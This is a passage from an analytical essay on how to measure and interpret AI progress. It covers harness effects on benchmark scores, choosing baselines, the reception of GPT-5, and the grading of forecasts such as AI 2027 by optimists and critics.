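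The score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model, stores what has happened so far and passes on the model's actions. When METR moved its original tasks to a different harness, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of that could be chance, but GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old harness. The differences between harnesses were very small on METR's new task set, so the effect varies between task sets.

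GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can affect a score. The benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments and tests whether it can efficiently work out what to do. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that on the same day the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI's announcement gives the 99.9% figure.

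Both figures are correct, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other companies' models, because the software is the same for all of them. The 99.9% is better evidence of what a customer might get from the model and OpenAI's software together. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. On a chart of model progress, a rise from 0.5% to 99.9% would include 37 points that the model gained only with OpenAI's software, and nobody knows how much the March models would have gained from software designed for them.

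### What each baseline can show

Even if two scores are comparable, the baseline determines what the difference between them means.

| Baseline | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The best chatbot has improved | Whether the improvement was unusual |
| Extended trend | Progress is faster or slower than in the chosen period | Whether anyone expected that |
| Earlier forecast | Progress is ahead of or behind what that forecaster expected | Whether the forecast was sensible |
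| Human performance | The chatbot does as well as those people under those conditions | How fast it got there |
| Equal cost | The same money or time buys better results | How good the best chatbot is at any price |

GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 points can be compared with the first two baselines. The best score up to June was Claude Fable 5's 162.5, so Astra beat the no-change baseline by 4.5 points. It was less than 2 points above the trend for reasoning models. But the slower trend for models without that kind of reasoning, extended to September 2026, gives about 145 points, which would put Astra 22 points ahead. That trend would have been a poor choice by early 2025, since reasoning models were already setting the records. Even so, the comparison shows that "ahead of trend" means little unless the writer specifies which trend.

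An earlier forecast is the only baseline that can show whether progress was faster than someone expected. Ho and colleagues published one in late 2025, although they called it naive. They extended their trend of 0.55 units a year to about 4.4 units by October 2028. If we convert units into index points using the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, their trend implies about 166 points for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 would then be roughly seven months ahead of the forecast. The conversion is rough, and the change of method could affect the result, so it would be premature to call the forecast too slow.

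Human baselines need more detail than most reports give. A claim that a chatbot "matches humans" could refer to students or experts, working for five minutes or a week, with or without a search engine. A model that scored 70% on MATH would do better than some of the students who tried it and worse than others. Pay matters too, because people on a flat fee have little reason to hurry, while people who earn a bonus for speed may give up on the hardest tasks. If a study averages the times of only the people who finished, it leaves out those who struggled most.

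If METR's testers take twice as long as experienced employees would on every task, all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time is still correct. Errors in human times distort the doubling time if they grow with task length. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, METR's horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 320 in 986 days, or one doubling every 151 days. If the times for the longest tasks were twice as high as they should be and Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 160 minutes, the doubling time would be 179 days. This is a good reason to measure human times for more of the 26 long tasks that have only estimates.

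Comparing models at equal cost can reveal progress that top scores don't show. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. The top score hadn't moved, but the same budget could pay for two and a half times as many tasks. Comparing models at equal time can also reveal progress. In OpenAI's simulations for OSWorld 2.0, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. If Sol had been limited to 40 minutes, it would presumably have scored no more than its 65.7%, so Astra's lead at equal time is probably at least the reported 7 points.

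Higher prices can also account for part of an improvement. Astra scored 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, but OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much for each unit of text. Across the market, the price of a given level of performance is still falling quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found it was falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. That supports a claim that chatbots are becoming more affordable, but not that they give patients better advice.

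### From coding and mathematics to conversation

These measures mostly test coding, mathematics and reasoning, a limitation that both Ho and colleagues and METR acknowledge. The speed-up since 2024 may not extend even to all kinds of programming. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, although the test had few results from before reasoning models and could have missed an acceleration. Since faster progress may not carry over from one kind of programming to another, it would be unwise to assume that it carries over to conversation.

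Establishing a link between the index and conversation requires evidence from models that have taken both kinds of test. Ho and colleagues' comparison of their capability scores with METR's horizons shows how to check for one. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and used it to predict the horizons of the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. However, two measures that both rise over the years will be correlated even if they are only weakly related otherwise. A stricter check would test whether, among models released in the same few months, those with higher index scores also do better in conversation.

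Li and colleagues' experiment, which gave models a request one piece at a time, allows a small comparison of this kind. DeepSeek V3.2 has about 146 points on the index and GPT-4o about 129, yet DeepSeek's score fell slightly more in conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna, with 156 points, had the smallest loss of the three. A higher index score therefore does not guarantee a smaller loss, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and a model that loses more points can still finish with the higher score.

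Users' experience can also differ from the index. In *AI #195*, Zvi notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, but early user feedback was unpromising. After more time with the model, he judged it intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is the opinion of one experienced user doing his own kind of work, so it is a reason to collect evidence from ordinary users, but not to dismiss the index.

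To measure the speed of progress in conversation itself, researchers would have to repeat the same conversational test for several years, with the tasks, scoring and software fixed. They would also need to hold back some questions to detect leaks and rerun old models beside new ones. The test would need real participants, because simulated patients in Bean's medical trial did much better than real ones. The trial's control group is also a useful baseline. If people with a 2028 chatbot chose the right care much more often than people with a search engine, that would be direct evidence of better help, and repeating the trial every year would show how fast the advantage grew.

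## Why do optimists and critics read the same trend differently?

Optimists and critics mostly accept the same benchmark scores. They disagree about what to compare those scores with and whether a higher score means a chatbot is more useful.

### Three readings

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has argued for years that progress is faster than expected. In a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that "most experts were surprised by progress in language models in 2022 and 2023." She relied on the MATH and MMLU contest, the surveys of researchers, and what scientists said afterwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for example, had thought anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and said the progress "so completely caught me off guard". Such remarks are weaker evidence than recorded forecasts, because people who weren't surprised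 have less reason to speak up. But many recorded forecasts of benchmark scores were also too low, including those of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in late 2025.

Cotra now thinks she was too cautious herself. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The published record on 22 November was 17 hours and 25 minutes, below her January median and near the bottom of her range. But METR has too few long tasks to measure such horizons reliably, so her January forecast may still have been far too low.

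On the second reading, progress is fast but on trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a fairly steady pace since 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored about what the trend predicted. If this reading is right, the forecasters who were surprised had not extrapolated the trend. This reading has the advantage of being testable, because anyone can extrapolate the trend before the next model comes out and compare the prediction with the model's score.

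Critics hold that progress is real but falls short of what companies promised, or that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Marcus describes the trend as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." He argues that language models cope badly with problems unlike those in their training data, and that making the models bigger won't fix this. Marcus also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's description of GPT-4 as an "off-ramp" on the way to artificial general intelligence. On this view, language models may keep improving without leading to a machine that can do whatever people can, so rising scores don't contradict it.

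### The release of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and people using all three readings commented on it within days. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had raised expectations. According to Futurism, he promised in February that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At the launch he compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

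In *GPT-5*, Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He noted that it was barely better than xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. It still broke the rules of chess. Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his first questions correctly. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, went further and declared a plateau.

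Those who compared GPT-5 with a trend disagreed. METR had measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, a record at the time. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, called the model "somewhat above-trend", as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford judged the model's results on METR's tasks and on FrontierMath to be in line with past progress. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #61*, compared GPT-5 with the 2023 version of GPT-4 and found a step change.

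Both sides used accurate numbers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* gives the model 150 points on the index, 3 more than Grok 4 and about 24 more than the original GPT-4. GPT-4 had seemed a huge advance partly because few comparable models came between it and GPT-3. By August 2025, several companies had been releasing better models every few months, so most of the 24-point gain was already publicly available in other models. Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes in *GPT-5*, thought the improvement between April 2024 and April 2025 alone was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

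Altman's February promise was about progress from GPT-4, so Grok 4 is the wrong baseline for checking it. Epoch AI found dramatic gains in both leaps, but it used different benchmarks for each, based on what people cared about at the time. The promise therefore looks defensible, though nobody can say that the leaps were equal. The claim about a PhD-level expert in any subject is easier to reject, because a chess expert knows the rules of chess and the new model apparently did not.

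The critics had a weaker case when they treated GPT-5 as proof that scaling had stopped working. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model, said that each earlier generation used about 100 times as much computing power in its initial training as the one before, and that GPT-5 did not. OpenAI had aimed for a cheap, widely usable product. Futurism reports that one standard test cost $30 to run with GPT-5 and $400 with Claude Opus 4.1, although Claude was more accurate. A critic could fairly suspect that OpenAI would have built a much larger model if it had expected one to be worth the money, but GPT-5's scores can't confirm this.

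Some of the disappointment came from people who used ChatGPT for conversation. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, reports that more than 4,000 people signed a petition within days to get the older GPT-4o back. That is about one signature for every 175,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users, and a petition doesn't measure how many others were pleased. Many users also may not have been talking to the model that had set the records, because GPT-5 passed each request to one of several models. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who noted that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index at its high setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal one. A tester and a free user could therefore reach opposite verdicts on "GPT-5" and both be right.

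A researcher quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) called GPT-5 "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting", though still better than the previous model.

### GPT-5 fifteen months later

GPT-5 ranked first of the 136 models on Epoch AI's index when it came out. By 22 November 2026 it was 71st of 242.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Best score by 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 173 |
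| ARC-AGI-2 | 10% | 96% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected version | 22% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | 25% | 55% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 83% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3 h 23 min | 17 h 25 min |

(GPT-5's horizon is longer than the one announced at its release because METR has since changed its tasks and method.)

Progress did not plateau on these measures. The best score on the index rose by 23 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, about as much as in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On ARC-AGI-2, which Marcus had used to criticize GPT-5, the best score rose from 16%, set by Grok 4, to 96%. SWE-bench Verified is the exception, but its faulty tests leave little room for scores to rise above 83%.

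These gains refute the claim that returns were diminishing, if that meant returns in benchmark scores, but not Marcus' claim that "pure scaling" is a dead end. Companies have changed their training methods and the software around their models as well as the models' size, and the scores can't separate the effects. The table also can't show whether chatbots have stopped making the mistakes he listed. To find out, someone would have to give his chess and image problems to GPT-5 and a current model under the same conditions.

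### More impressive or more useful?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tries to reconcile the camps by arguing that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 AI Digest survey largely supports him, except on revenue. Respondents forecast benchmark scores well, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold in a year, to almost double their forecast. This suggests that models became useful faster than either camp expected.

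Revenue is good evidence that customers find something worth paying for, but a poor measure of how useful a typical conversation is, because the money may come from a few heavy users such as programmers. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. It also warned that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies set aside for customers.

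Revenue also fell short of some optimists' expectations. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on superintelligence sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year. A scorecard of the essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), puts the most generous estimate in March 2026 at about $60 billion. Revenue can therefore be twice what one group of optimists forecast and still be well below what another expected.

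Measurements of programmers' work support Patel better. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, developers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff estimated a speed-up of about four times. Staff at an AI company may use the tools better than others do, or may overrate their own product. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects very fast progress, weighed these sources and settled on a factor of two.

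Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects benchmark scores to rise quickly but still thinks human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI contrasts him with Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median date was about 2031. Both can expect the same scores next year, but they disagree about what those scores imply for real work. A benchmark problem in machine learning usually has a clear goal and quick feedback, whereas a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and several tasks at once. If Erdil is right, a model could master benchmark problems long before it could take over real research projects. Another record score therefore wouldn't give him reason to change his mind, nor would a year of flat scores prove him right.

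In January 2026, Cotra tried to forecast tasks closer to ordinary life. She gave five tasks an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and another five a 20% chance, which implies five successes by December. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counts two clear successes by 13 August: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Two more were arguable. She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

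AI did less well on tasks that involve dealing with people. Cotra couldn't find a documented case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and she considered a wedding for 100 guests clearly out of reach. She blames poor reliability and judgement, which matter more when the AI has to negotiate with caterers and keep track of replies. Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions while these tasks were roughly on track, a pattern close to Patel's. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to favour AI.

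### Average success or worst mistakes?

Trend analysts usually count how often a model succeeds, while critics collect its mistakes. METR's 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to fail half the time. Marcus wrote that he would have been impressed if users had gone a week without finding large numbers of ridiculous errors in GPT-5, but they found some within hours.

To his credit, he stated his standard openly, but it becomes harder to meet as a chatbot gains users. If each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users had asked one question, and only one answer in a million had been ridiculous, the first week would still have produced 700 ridiculous answers. A collection of mistakes shows that a kind of failure still exists. Finding out whether it has become rarer requires asking old and new models the same random sample of questions and counting the failures.

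Optimists and critics disagree over whether more training of the same kind will make the systems reliable. Optimists haven't denied that the systems are unreliable now. *AI 2027* predicted that the AI agents of 2025, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would be impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. Its authors later graded that prediction as broadly accurate. The office-workflow test described earlier gives some support to those who think more training will help, since GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent than GPT-5.2. But Astra still failed at least once on more than half of the tasks.

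### The grading of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, companies fully automate programming in 2027 and build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, later that year. The project included many numbers so that it could check the scenario later.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the numbers for 2025 moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something due 20 months after the scenario's publication would take 20 ÷ 0.65, or about 31 months, and the scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

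| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June | October |

The 65% depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors chose the less flattering method because they considered computing power a less direct sign of what AI can do.

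In August 2026 the group regraded the scenario and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, with Kokotajlo using 75%. The group had dropped the predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the large miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. Because of this change, the new estimate doesn't show that AI had sped up by that much. The group also listed new failures: China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and public concern about AI had risen much less than predicted.

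In the summer of 2025, AI progress beat cautious forecasts and fell short of bold ones. In July, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters in 2022 had given a 2.3% chance. In the same weeks, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 72% to 74.5%, while *AI 2027* had forecast 85%. Quoting only one of these results would make AI seem either far ahead of expectations or far behind them.

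Progress can also fall behind *AI 2027* without falling behind its authors' own forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030, so a pace below 1 was roughly what he expected. He adds that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, which the authors accepted to have something specific to discuss.

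### Better tests or moved goalposts?

When a model passes a test and critics propose a harder one, optimists often accuse them of changing the standard, and critics answer that the old test was flawed. One way to judge is to ask when the critics first objected. They are being consistent if they rejected the test before a machine passed it, as Copeland and others had good reason to do with very short Turing tests, but not if they accepted the test and found fault with it only afterwards.

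Results on a new test also shouldn't cancel results on an old one. Critics in August 2025 cited ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that progress had stalled, so the later score of 96% counts against them, even though its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which measures something different, was very hard for models when it came out.

Marcus has kept his standard unusually constant. In *What to expect when you're expecting*, he made his predictions about GPT-5 by taking an essay he had written about GPT-4 in December 2022 and replacing the name. Reusing the wording keeps him from shifting the standard, but it also hides partial progress, because a prediction that a model will still make foolish mistakes comes true whether it makes them in one answer out of ten or one out of a thousand. He did acknowledge some progress in August 2025, when GPT-5 correctly counted the letter *r* in "blueberries". Optimists can fairly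 ask him to credit such fixes, but a company may have trained its model on the famous examples, so he can fairly ask for new ones.

Optimists have also changed the standard they measure progress against. The graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error and showed time horizons growing too fast. Progress in 2025 ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that graph and 1.04 times the pace predicted by the corrected curve. The forecasters reported both figures. The published graph is the right baseline for judging what they told people in April 2025, while the corrected curve is better for judging their model of AI progress.

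Cotra had a similar problem with her January prediction that AI had about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer-science journal. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the systems still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. The milestone was still open under its original wording, but Cotra called it "beaten in spirit" while admitting that it was ambiguous.

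### Dated predictions from both camps

The clairvoyant test for resolution criteria applies equally to critics and company heads.

| Source | Prediction | Result by November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | late 2022 | ahead of forecast |
| Marcus, early 2024 | GPT-5 will be delayed | released in August 2025 | right, by his account |
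| Marcus, before August 2025 | OpenAI will save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable | it didn't, he says | wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents will "materially change the output of companies" in 2025 | programmers adopted them, few others did | too vague to settle |
| Altman, February 2025 | GPT-5 will be as big a leap as GPT-4 was | large gains on different tests | no agreed measure |
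| Anthropic | powerful AI by early 2027 | not yet due | open |
| LeCun | GPT-4 is an "off-ramp" | no deadline given | can't be checked |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as almost entirely right, but notes that AI mastered Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted and that the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. Marcus (2025), in *GPT 4.5 is no GPT-5*, claims credit for foreseeing GPT-5's delay. He deserves some, but one late product is weak evidence about the pace of the whole field, since rivals may release theirs on time. IEEE Spectrum (2025) quotes Altman's January prediction from a blog post and says reality fell short of it. That is fair for the personal assistants that companies advertised, but less clear for programming, because Anthropic's coding tool was already bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

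Neither optimists nor critics have a long list of clear successes here, and vague wording is a bigger problem than wrong answers. Some predictions made in reply to *AI 2027* are also vague. The sceptical post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that nothing "particularly scary" will happen by the end of 2027 and that AI won't be "meaningfully" improving itself. Readers could easily disagree about whether either prediction came true.

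Predictions that something dramatic won't happen soon come true more often than predictions that it will, so comparing sceptics and optimists fairly requires probabilities. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance, after defining "powerful AI" more precisely. Suppose an optimist gave it 50%. If the deadline passes without such a system, as it probably will, the sceptical forecast gets a Brier score of 0.004 and the optimistic one gets 0.25, where lower is better. If the system arrives in time, the scores are 0.88 and 0.25.

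### What would change their minds?

Cotra's reading would lose support if results fell above and below the median forecasts about equally often for several years, in a broad group of forecasters that included the experts who were too cautious before. One good year from AI Digest's volunteers isn't enough. The on-trend reading would lose support if new models repeatedly landed outside the 90% interval of a trend that Epoch AI had fixed beforehand, and Epoch AI hadn't changed its method in between.

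The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved in both directions. The dates moved later during 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026 and AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of that year. If revenue reached that level but careful trials still found small speed-ups, that would support Patel's distinction between impressive and useful, and weaken the case for forecasts based on revenue.

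Erdil would need to see AI take over long, messy projects, since he already expects high scores. For Marcus, the most telling evidence would be a steep fall in the error rate on problems that a neutral group wrote after the models finished training. If that happened with models of the present design, he would have to give up the claim that they are stuck. If benchmark scores kept rising while the error rate on those problems hardly moved, optimists would have to explain why.
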